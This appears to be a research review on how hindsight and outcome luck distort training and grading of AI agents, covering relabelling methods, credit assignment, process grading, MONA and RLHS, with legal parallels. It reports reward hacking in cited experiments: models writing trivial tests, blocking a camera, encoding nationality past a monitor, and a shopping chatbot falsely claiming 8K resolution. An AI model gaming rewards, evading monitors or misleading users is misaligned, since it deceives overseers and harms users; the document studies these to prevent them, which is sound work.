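An agent that almost never succeeds scores 0 on nearly every run, and those identical scores give a training algorithm nothing to compare. For example, a robot learning to push a block to an exact spot may miss thousands of times, but each miss still shows how to move the block to where it stopped. Hindsight relabelling trains on such a run as if the result it reached had been its goal.

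### Hindsight Experience Replay

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced Hindsight Experience Replay, or HER, in 2017. It trains agents that receive a goal as part of their input, and it works like this:

1. The agent receives a goal, such as pushing the block to point A, and acts. The block stops at point B.
2. The algorithm stores every step of the run together with the original goal.
3. When it later draws a step for training, it sometimes keeps point A as the goal. More often, it substitutes a result that the same run went on to reach, such as point B.
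4. It recalculates the reward for the substituted goal, so that reaching B counts as a success, and updates its estimate of how good the action was for that goal.

If a certain push from a certain position always moves the block to B, that push is a good way to reach B from there, whatever the agent intended. Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove a general version of this in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They show that HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the action fix the next state, and every goal can be reached from every starting point. Unbiased here means that once HER's estimates are correct, further updates leave them unchanged on average.

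Their other theorem shows how HER can fail when outcomes depend on chance. They take any finite environment and add one action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. HER overestimates the value of this jump for every goal, because it records the jump as a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in. In their experiments, the agent learned to jump every time. Blier and Ollivier compare the error to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found in people.

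A version with a single step shows the size of the error. Suppose the jump leads to one of ten end states with equal probability, and each task names one of the ten as the goal. The true chance of reaching the goal is 10%. If the algorithm relabels half of the data, the jump succeeds in 10% of the original half and in all of the relabelled half, so the estimate is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.55

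Developers usually relabel more than half of the goals. With four relabelled goals for each original one, the estimate would be 82%, and with eight it would be 90%.

HER's overestimates would do little harm if they were equal for every action, but they can rank a worse action above a better one. Suppose the agent can aim for the goal instead of jumping, and aiming works 30% of the time and otherwise lands the agent in a ditch. Of 100 such runs, 50 keep their original goal, and 15 of those succeed. The algorithm relabels the other 50 with the place they reached. Fifteen of these reached the goal and still count as successes, while the 35 that ended in the ditch become examples of reaching the ditch and no longer count as failures to reach the goal. The agent therefore sees 30 successes in 65 runs, or 46%, and will prefer the jump, although aiming works three times as often.

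Whether an environment is deterministic depends on what the agent can see. In the backup case, someone who had opened the file could predict exactly what skipping the check would lead to. The agent can't see whether rows are missing, so it can't be sure of the result, and the theorem for deterministic environments does not apply.

### Putting the failures back

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the error in hindsight experience replay (HER) as survivorship bias. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching a goal, HER substitutes that goal only in runs where the event did not happen. In the paper's simulated traffic task, a car trained with HER learned to run the red light.

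Their correction uses importance sampling, which gives each training example a weight to compensate for how often it turns up. A lucky step makes a goal easier to reach, and so makes HER more likely to choose that goal when it relabels the run. The example should therefore count for less, in proportion to

chance of reaching the goal before the step's result / chance after it

This is not enough by itself. If a step puts a goal out of reach, HER never selects that goal from the run, so there is no example to weight. USHER therefore mixes in goals drawn at random, regardless of what the run achieved. If α is the share of random goals, the weight becomes

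before / (α × before + (1 − α) × after)

In the ten-state example, half of the goals are random, so α is 0.5. The chance of landing on the goal is 0.1 before the jump. Afterwards it is 1 if the agent landed there and 0 otherwise.

| | Share of data | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landed on the goal** | 55% | 0.18 | 10% |
| **Landed elsewhere** | 45% | 2 | 90% |

The weighted estimate equals the true chance, 10%. In a real task, a neural network has to estimate the chances, and extreme weights make training unstable, so USHER limits them. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance when they kept the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the ten-state example, those limits would lower the estimate only from 55% to 42%, leaving much of the bias.

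Even so, the correction helped. In a task where a robot throws a ball and wind may blow it off course, USHER succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. It matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks. On a physical robot, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and HER in 4, but that is too few attempts to be conclusive. The proof also assumes that nothing relevant is hidden from the agent, which excludes cases like the missing rows. The throwing task violates this assumption too, because the wind stays fixed throughout a run, yet USHER still did better there.

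### Imitating runs with high rewards

A Decision Transformer is a model trained to predict an agent's next action from the current state and the total reward the run later received. A developer then specifies a high reward, and the model picks the kind of action that usually came before one. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method has the same flaw as HER.

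In their example, the training data contain three actions equally often. The first always earns 1. The second is a gamble that earns 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the first action and one third took the second. A model asked for a reward of 1 will therefore take the second action a third of the time and average −0.17. More data would not help, because selecting the runs that earned 1 leaves out those in which the gamble failed.

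Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained by this kind of imitation can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a past run reached the goal reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. A reward of 1 fails this test because it reveals that any gamble in the run succeeded.

The ESPER method sorts runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels every run with the average reward of its group. In the gambling example, the groups can be the three actions, so a winning gamble gets the label −2.5. The model trained on these labels always took the safe action. ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, while imitation based on actual rewards scored 0.80. At the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

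ESPER's labels would also work in the backup case. Suppose a model learns from an agent that checks half of the time. If a developer asks the model for a successful run, it will check 55% of the time, the same rate as after one round of imitating successes. With ESPER's labels, runs with a check would get 0.98 and runs without one 0.80, whatever happened to the data, so a model asked for 0.98 would always check.

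### Relabelling the failures of language agents

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies relabelling to a language model that works towards a target in a multi-step arithmetic problem. If the model misses, the algorithm rewrites the target in the prompt to match the result the model reached. Arithmetic suits relabelling well because the same valid steps always give the same answer.

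It is harder to tell what a robot or a web agent has achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify from video what a robot accomplished in a failed run, then makes that the run's instruction.

In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) relabels failed runs on websites and with software tools. If an agent compares seven suppliers and finds only one just above the price limit, it has failed the task but made a good comparison. One language model writes a new request that the run satisfies, and a different model must agree that the run satisfies it. From 3,000 failed website runs, Ding obtained 2,144 new training examples. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with them solved 26.5% of unseen tasks, compared with 17.8% after training on successful runs alone. Human reviewers judged 97.1% of a sample of the new requests valid.

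Ding treats a request as valid only if it is consistent with what the agent observed and both models accept the run as a successful example of it. Neither condition tests whether the same actions would work again. Suppose someone asks an agent for a morning train, and it clicks "any available train" and gets the 15:40. If the run is relabelled as a request for the 15:40, the booking is correct, but a model trained on it may click "any available train" the next time someone wants that departure. Ding discards runs with serious reasoning errors, which may remove some of these cases. A more direct check would be to repeat the actions several times under the new request and keep the run only if they usually work.

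### Giving credit after the result is known

Hindsight can also help without any change to the goal. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, use the result of a run to estimate how relevant each action was to it. If h is the agent's history, a its action and y something that happened later, their hindsight ratio is

P(a | h, y) / π(a | h) = P(y | h, a) / P(y | h)

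The left side compares how often the agent took the action in runs that led to y with how often it took the action overall. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. If the action made no difference to y, the ratio is 1.

For a backup agent that checks half of the time, the ratio for checking is 1.10 when the data survive and 0.18 when they are lost. The ratio for skipping the check is 0.90 when the data survive and 1.82 when they are lost. The algorithm estimates an action's value by multiplying each run's reward by the action's ratio and averaging over all runs, including those in which the agent did something else. If the reward is 1 when the data survive, which happens in 89% of runs, and 0 otherwise, this gives the correct values of 1.10 × 0.89 = 0.98 for checking and 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80 for skipping. A run in which the agent skipped the check and the data survived by luck adds slightly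 more to the estimate for checking than to the one for skipping. Knowing the result therefore does no harm here, as long as the ratios are accurate.

The method also needs a description of the result that includes everything the reward depends on. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests hindsight credit assignment on a task where the first action leads to one of two branches. Skill determines the reward in one branch, and a coin toss determines it in the other. The method fails because both branches end with the same observation. Similarly, if every migration ended with the message "migration finished" and the algorithm used only that message, all the ratios would be 1, and both actions would appear to be worth 0.89.

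### Using only what the agent did not affect

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a different use of hindsight with a story about Alice, who is new in town and joins a soccer game. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. If the algorithm takes Megan's skill into account, it predicts a win anyway and gives Alice's actions little credit.

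The algorithm may use Megan's skill because Alice did nothing to affect it. In general, let Φ be the information from hindsight and V(h,Φ) the average reward given the history and that information. The algorithm can score each run by R − V(h,Φ), its reward minus this baseline, if

P(a | h, Φ) = π(a | h)

This means that knowing Φ would not help someone guess which action the agent had taken. When this holds, the average update stays correct, and the scores vary no more than with an ordinary baseline.

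In the backup case, Φ could be the state of the backup and whether the status report would detect a problem. Neither depends on whether the agent checks. For an agent that checks half of the time, the scores are:

| Backup and status report | Share of runs | Baseline | Score for checking | Score for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup complete** | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Backup incomplete, report would show it** | 18% | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
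| **Backup incomplete, report would miss it** | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that checks and still loses the data now scores 0, instead of −0.89 with the ordinary baseline. The average update towards checking is still 0.18, but the standard deviation across runs falls from 0.60 to 0.38. The average update therefore reaches twice its standard error after about 18 runs instead of 44.

Now suppose Φ were only the text of the status report. The report appears in the transcript only if the agent asked for it, so Φ would reveal the action. The baseline would be at least 0.97 for runs with a check and 0.80 for runs without one. Each action would score zero on average, and the agent would learn nothing about whether to check. The paper compares this effect to learned helplessness, because the algorithm attributes everything to chance. The condition separates skill from luck by letting the baseline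 include facts the agent could not change, but not the consequences of its own choice.

Developers don't always know which facts meet the condition. The paper's method therefore trains one network to extract useful information from the whole run and a second to guess the agent's action from that information. It penalises the first network whenever the second's guesses improve. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key, collect apples and then open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, at random from run to run, and this variation made it hard to detect the value of picking up the key. The new method quickly learned to open the door, while a standard method took about three billion steps to learn to open it 80% of the time.

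However, the new method did worse than the standard one on a separate task that involved almost no luck. Its hindsight information still revealed a little about the action, so the method attributed some results the agent had caused to chance.

These scores suit training better than grading. An agent that skips the check scores 0 in 82% of runs, so anyone who judged single runs by these scores would excuse most careless agents, just as the grader who opened the backup file would.

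### RELACE

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the hindsight ratio to language agents in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A language agent can write so many different actions that counting how often each one preceded a success is impractical. Their method, HCAPO, instead adds the successful result to the prompt and measures how likely the model then is to write the action it actually took.

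An action can get a high score in this way just because the model would have written it anyway. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects for this by scoring each action under two prompts. The first is the original prompt. The second keeps the recent history but replaces the task with an instruction to reach the exact final observation of the run. For both scores, the model only calculates the probability of the words already in the transcript.

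RELACE divides the score from the changed prompt by the original score, scales the ratios by their average over the run, and limits them to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies each step's share of the reward by the resulting weight and compares the step with actions that other runs took in a similar situation. It then adds the result to the ordinary group-relative score for the whole run.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RELACE completed 96.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 79.4% of the shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training with group-relative scoring alone (GRPO) reached 77.9% and 71.4%. Removing the division by the original score lowered RELACE's WebShop result to 75.8%, which suggests that scoring each action twice is worthwhile. The extra scoring took about 8% of the training time.

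The final observation in RELACE depends on what the agent did, so the method does not meet the condition for counterfactual credit assignment. The original hindsight ratio does not meet it either, but an exact ratio corrects for this dependence. RELACE has only a language model's judgment of how well an action fits the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that their weights measure relevance in retrospect, not causal contribution, and that the theory does not show that their estimates are unbiased.

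The difference matters for lucky runs. When an agent skips the check and the data survive, the exact ratio for skipping is 0.90. But an instruction to reach a screen that shows every record in place is almost the same as the original task, so the model would probably give skipping about the same probability under either prompt. The lucky agent would then keep its full credit. If the run succeeded, RELACE also cancels any negative result of the step-by-step comparison, which would remove even a correct penalty for skipping. The ordinary score for the whole run favours checking on average, so the agent may still learn to check, but RELACE's weights would contribute little to that learning.

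*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hindsight ratio without asking a model for its impression. It shows that in a deterministic environment, the ratio equals the probability of success after the step divided by the probability before it. The method estimates both probabilities by combining all the runs in a group and averaging the outcomes that followed each state. If the next state is partly random, the formula counts luck in reaching that state as part of the action's credit.

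One of their tests supports using averages. When they valued each state by the best continuation in any run instead of the average, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

The reported gains are hard to compare because the GRPO results differ so much between papers. These are success rates for the same seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method and source | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
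|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HCAPO** (Tan and colleagues) | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| **GraphHCA** (Zhu and colleagues) | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| **RELACE** (Chakrabarti and Indurthi) | 83.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |

HCAPO scored 73.8% on WebShop, clearly above the GRPO result in its own paper but below the GRPO results in the other two papers. RELACE also discounted later rewards at a different rate than GiGPO, one of its main competitors, so some of its advantage over GiGPO may come from that difference.

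Each of the three methods improves on GRPO in its own paper, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi did not vary how much of the result depended on chance. Training with RELACE in a simulator like Sakib's, which has random tool faults, would show whether RELACE's weights still help when good actions can fail and careless ones can succeed.

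## Does grading the process keep the grader to the agent's information?

Process grading scores the steps of a run as well as its result. A grader can score every step while knowing how the run ended, so process grading does not by itself prevent hindsight, even though each step comes before the result.

Grading the process comes from mathematics, where two mistakes can cancel out and leave the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving a model feedback on each step of its working. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) extended this work and showed that training on final answers alone can reward faulty reasoning.

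Mathematics is a convenient case for grading the process because the solver can see the whole problem. A step that divides by zero is wrong given what the solver could see, and knowing the final answer doesn't change that. But if an agent deletes a customer table after the status report reads "complete", the deletion looks much worse to a grader who knows that rows were missing.

### How hindsight gets into step scores

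A grader who scores step 10 from a finished transcript can also read steps 11 to 20. All six AI judges that Liu and colleagues tested scored the same action higher when they could see the rest of the run.

Hindsight can also enter through the labels. Labeling steps by hand is slow, so developers often compute the labels from results. In a common method, a model tries to finish the task several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

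In the backup case, this score depends on what the developer keeps fixed. Suppose the agent read "complete" and deleted the table, but the backup was incomplete. If the developer restores a saved copy of the environment and replays the deletion eight times, the same rows are missing each time and the step scores 0. If each replay draws a new backup from those whose report reads "complete", about 97.6% of replays keep the data. Only the second score estimates decision quality. The first looks like a score for the process, but it depends on the contents of the backup file, which the agent had not opened.

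### Judges that see only the past

A grader can keep a step score close to the agent's information by comparing the step with the evidence the agent found. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) gives each reasoning step a 1 if retrieved evidence supports its factual claims and a 0 otherwise. A step that said "the report lists the backup as complete" would score 1 if the report did list it that way, even if the report was wrong. This score tests the agent's claims, but not whether it was wise to act on them.

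Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had AI judges assess actions as well. For each step, the judge received the agent's tools, everything the agent had seen so far and what it did next. The judge did not receive any later steps or its own earlier verdicts. It then decided whether the step contained an error and explained why.

The agents worked on customer-support and data-analysis tasks. Three professional data scientists then reviewed 1,131 of the judges' criticisms.

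| Judge | Criticisms | Correct, with a sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort** | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort** | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| **All** | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Restricting what a judge sees doesn't make it a good judge. The same model raised false alarms more than twice as often with less reasoning. The reviewers read only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so the figures don't show how many errors the judges missed.

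The reviewers saw the whole run, including its later steps. If a judge flags an agent for skipping the backup check and the reviewer sees that the records survived, the reviewer may mark the criticism as a false alarm, even though the judge was right about the risk. Pisupati and colleagues suggest using the reviewers' labels to train better judges. A judge trained on such labels could learn to overlook skipped checks without ever seeing how a run ended. But the later steps may also help reviewers, for instance by showing what an odd-looking query was for, so it isn't clear whether they make the labels better or worse.

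### Checking what the agent looked at

*GroundEval* replaces the judge with fixed rules that check the agent's searches, the documents it opened and its citations against a record of access rights and dates.

Some of its questions ask what an employee could have known, such as whether Morgan could have known by March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. If the only warning is a report from March 12, an agent that uses it to answer "yes" has made a hindsight error. For these questions, the answer counts for 40% of the score and the search for evidence counts for 60%. The total is then multiplied by (1 − v)², where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a limit on time or access. A violation rate of 25% cuts the score by 44%.

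The March 5 limit is based on what Morgan could have known, but the rules apply it to the agent's own tool calls, so the agent violates them by opening the March 12 report. The agent has to work out what someone else could have known earlier. Graders of finished runs face the same task, so developers could test an AI judge on questions like these before trusting it with transcripts.

Other questions test whether the agent looked properly before reporting that something did not exist. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly reported that nobody had created a certain page, without ever opening it. It scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search, or 0.19 overall. Two AI judges, which were given only the question and the agent's written response, scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85. This shows the value of the tool record, but it doesn't show that AI judges would misread that record.

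To score such a search, someone has to list the places the agent should have looked, which means judging what information the agent could have obtained. *GroundEval* drafts the rules from an observed run, and a person then corrects them. If that person adds a folder because the missing page turned up there, the rules then reflect hindsight, which will affect the grade of every later run.

A grader who sees only one run, even a perfect record of it, can't tell whether the agent's answer depended on the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves that for any run, two agents could have produced the same steps and answer but would have responded differently to different evidence.

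Two agents might both request the status report, read "complete" and delete the table. If the report had read "failed", one would have made a fresh backup first, while the other would have deleted the table anyway. Their transcripts are identical, but the first agent had a 98% chance of keeping the data and the second had only 80%, the same as if it had skipped the check. To tell them apart, a grader has to run both agents again with a report that reads "failed".

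### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) restricted the use of hindsight in training to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were especially concerned with multi-step hacks, because each step may look harmless by itself.

Good step scores don't prevent this if the training algorithm also gives early steps credit for later rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI grader scored whether the tests were correct, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it wrote correct tests that used only a list already in order, then passed them with a program that returned its input unchanged.

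MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent one step at a time, and the reward for each step is

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must not use what happened after the action. This rules out step labels computed from results. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

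In another experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

In an example with invented step counts, the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack.

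In this experiment, approval was the value of the agent's next position, assuming the agent solves the task as intended from there. A first step towards the hole leaves 5 steps to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. If a first step towards blocking the camera leaves the intended solution 7 steps away, it scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The second box adds nothing to either score, so the agent has no reason to start the hack.

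*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's public data. The agent trained in the ordinary way hacked in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Approval was perfect in that comparison. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it, the agent had to consider rewards from more future steps to perform well. Looking further ahead also made hacking more likely, though with some settings the agent still performed well without hacking.

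MONA also removes some of the luck from training, although it wasn't designed to. Suppose the missing rows in the backup case are discovered only by a count several steps after the deletion. An overseer who has read the documented odds would value checking at 0.98 and skipping at 0.80 in every run, whatever the count showed. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the true expected value of what follows under the best possible behaviour. Immediate reward plus approval then equals decision quality, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. But luck still affects an action's immediate reward if its result is visible at once.

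A foresight grader's mistakes can be harmful because later results never correct them. Suppose the overseer hasn't read the documentation and thinks one backup in a hundred is incomplete, when the true figure is one in five. Suppose also that the overseer deducts 0.01 for the time checking takes. The overseer then values skipping at 0.990 and checking at 0.999 − 0.010 = 0.989, so the agent learns to skip the check. It loses data in 20% of runs, and those losses don't affect the approval it receives for skipping.

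The overseer may also understand less than the agent. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that learning such a move under MONA would be difficult or impossible, because the overseer would not approve it in advance. They proposed MONA for future systems whose mistakes people might be unable to detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

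### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might improve their forecasts by letting the task continue and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this with invented loan applications. A model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Its reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. They designed the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

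A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still scored well above 0.4 by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

They then changed how they computed approval for the summaries. A separate, fixed model read each summary and made a loan decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this led the fixed model to the "correct" answer. Training one step at a time did not prevent the hack once approval depended on an outcome.

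Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming approval, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| **Predicts how they would finish the task themselves** | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| **Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues** | Good actions that the overseer doesn't understand earn no credit |
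| **Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market** | The predictor may foresee a high reward without noting that it comes from a hack |
| **Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real** | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| **Lets the agent finish in a simulator** | The agent can exploit anything the simulator reproduces |
| **Lets the agent finish for real and uses the result** | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

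They expect the second way to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Heath reads the ranking as a conjecture that safety declines steadily as approval depends more on results, and built software to test that conjecture. In the new trials, two simple statistical models were trained on sample runs to predict intended behaviour and hacking, and approval was the difference between their predictions.

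The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single trial. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. These trials did not include approval from simulated or real results, so the loan experiment remains the main evidence for the conjecture.

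The conjecture is about errors in measuring a result, which, unlike luck, may not average out. If the count of surviving rows comes from a log the agent can edit, training may teach the agent to edit it.

### Showing evaluators the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for giving evaluators more hindsight. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings or preferences supply the reward. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice right after a conversation has to guess how well the advice will work. The chatbot can influence that guess, so training may teach it to raise expectations instead of giving better advice.

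Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot could see the product details. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and decided what to buy, if anything.

The simulated customer compared two conversations immediately in ordinary training, but in the new method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", it first learned whether the purchase had met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons per task for training.

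They measured the real value of the advice separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $1,000 model would have done scored 0.67. These are the results for one chatbot, Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real value |
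|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| **After a result simulated by the larger model** | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| **After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model** | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made customers very happy with bad purchases. In one example, it said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully said that none of the options had it.

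A study with 200 people and a different model, Llama 3 8B, gave similar results. Participants chose products with help from one of the two chatbots. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before buyers learned whether their product was suitable, and again afterward.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the result** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the result** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
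| **Real value** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings but clearly different second ratings. This is strong evidence that immediate feedback can be a poor measure of advice quality, at least when customers can't check the advice another way.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this method and still prefer foresight. They point to the loan experiment as a case where feedback from results led to a hack, and they would handle misleading advice by overseeing single steps better. They accept that MONA doesn't stop an agent from persuading its overseer that an action will turn out well, which is what the shop's chatbot learned to do.

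The two results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each agent knew when it acted. The chatbot could see that the television lacked 8K resolution, but the customer could not. The evaluator therefore mostly learned from the simulated outcome something the chatbot had known when it gave the advice. In the backup case, the grader learns from the outcome about missing rows that the agent had not seen, and so knows more than the agent did.

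Some product descriptions in the shop left the feature unspecified. If a chatbot honestly answers that it doesn't know and a customer buys the product anyway, a bad simulated result could still lower the chatbot's rating, which would be outcome bias in the ordinary sense.

### One real result or many simulated ones

Liang and colleagues define the hindsight value of advice as an average over the outcomes possible under a model, and they sample from those outcomes during training. Decision quality is also an average over possible outcomes, so simulation may be closer to it than a single real result is, depending on where the simulation starts and how accurate its probabilities are.

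A grader of the backup case should start each simulation from what the agent knew. As with the replayed deletions, starting from the actual backup file would make every simulated future end in data loss. Averaging the results removes the effect of luck after the starting point, but not the effect of facts already fixed in the simulator.

Accuracy matters less for one run than for many. Suppose a simulator puts the value of skipping the check at 0.90, when the correct figure is 0.80. With enough simulated futures, its estimate is wrong by 0.10. A single real result is either 0 or 1, and its typical error is the standard deviation:

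√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40

This flawed simulator is much better than the real result for grading a single run, so someone grading one decision has good reason to prefer it. But averaging n real results gives a typical error of 0.40/√n, which falls to 0.10 after 16 runs and keeps falling, while the simulator's error stays at 0.10 however many futures it generates. A developer training an agent over thousands of runs may therefore do better with real results, provided those results measure what matters.

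An agent can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated facts, because the simulator can work them out without seeing the conversation. But if the simulator wrongly treats 8K resolution as typical of cheap televisions, the chatbot can still earn better ratings by recommending them.

Consequences that take a long time to appear are harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks as it runs further ahead, but they don't prove that the simulation's forecasts are right. A shop can check in one step whether a television has 8K resolution, but whether a migrated database will cause trouble next year depends on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough in such cases.

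## How can a grading procedure separate the decision from its result?

Courts have worked on this problem for much longer than developers of AI agents, because most lawsuits begin after something has gone wrong.

In 1984, Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers thought Graham was drunk, handcuffed him and threw him into a police car. By the time Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop and let him go, Graham had a broken foot.

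In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge such force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The officers' motives don't matter, only whether the facts they faced justified the force. This standard is close to the prospective view, which judges an act by what the evidence supported.

Under the rule, a court can still consider what the officers had heard. Graham's friend had told Connor about the "sugar reaction", and Graham had asked the officers to look in his wallet for proof of his diabetes before they threw him into the car. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the force was reasonable. *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?* (Chang, 2022) notes criticism that the standard is vague and too deferential to the police. A grader who asks what a "reasonable agent" would have done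 faces the same difficulty unless someone has written down how likely each outcome was and how bad it would have been.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that company directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had lost the protection of this presumption. They had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when its shares traded at $38. They decided in a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk, with no documents in front of them. The court judged that decision only on the information "then reasonably available", which included answers to questions the directors had never asked. It rejected the directors' argument that it should also count what they learned over the next four months.

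Citigroup shareholders sued the directors over large losses on subprime mortgages. A law firm's summary, Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), quotes the judge's view that the shareholders were attacking decisions that, "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company". The court allowed only a claim about a $68 million severance package to proceed. The Trans Union board was liable despite obtaining a price 45% above the market, because it had not tried to find out what the company was worth.

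### Foresight and hindsight verdicts on the same precaution

A rule against hindsight helps only if people can follow it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with 76 Stanford students. Each student watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge. The city could spend $100,000 a year to employ an operator through the winter, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000.

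The students had to apply a test that Judge Learned Hand had set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. The city therefore needed an operator only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. At the planning meeting, 24% thought the city should hire an operator, while 57.7% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

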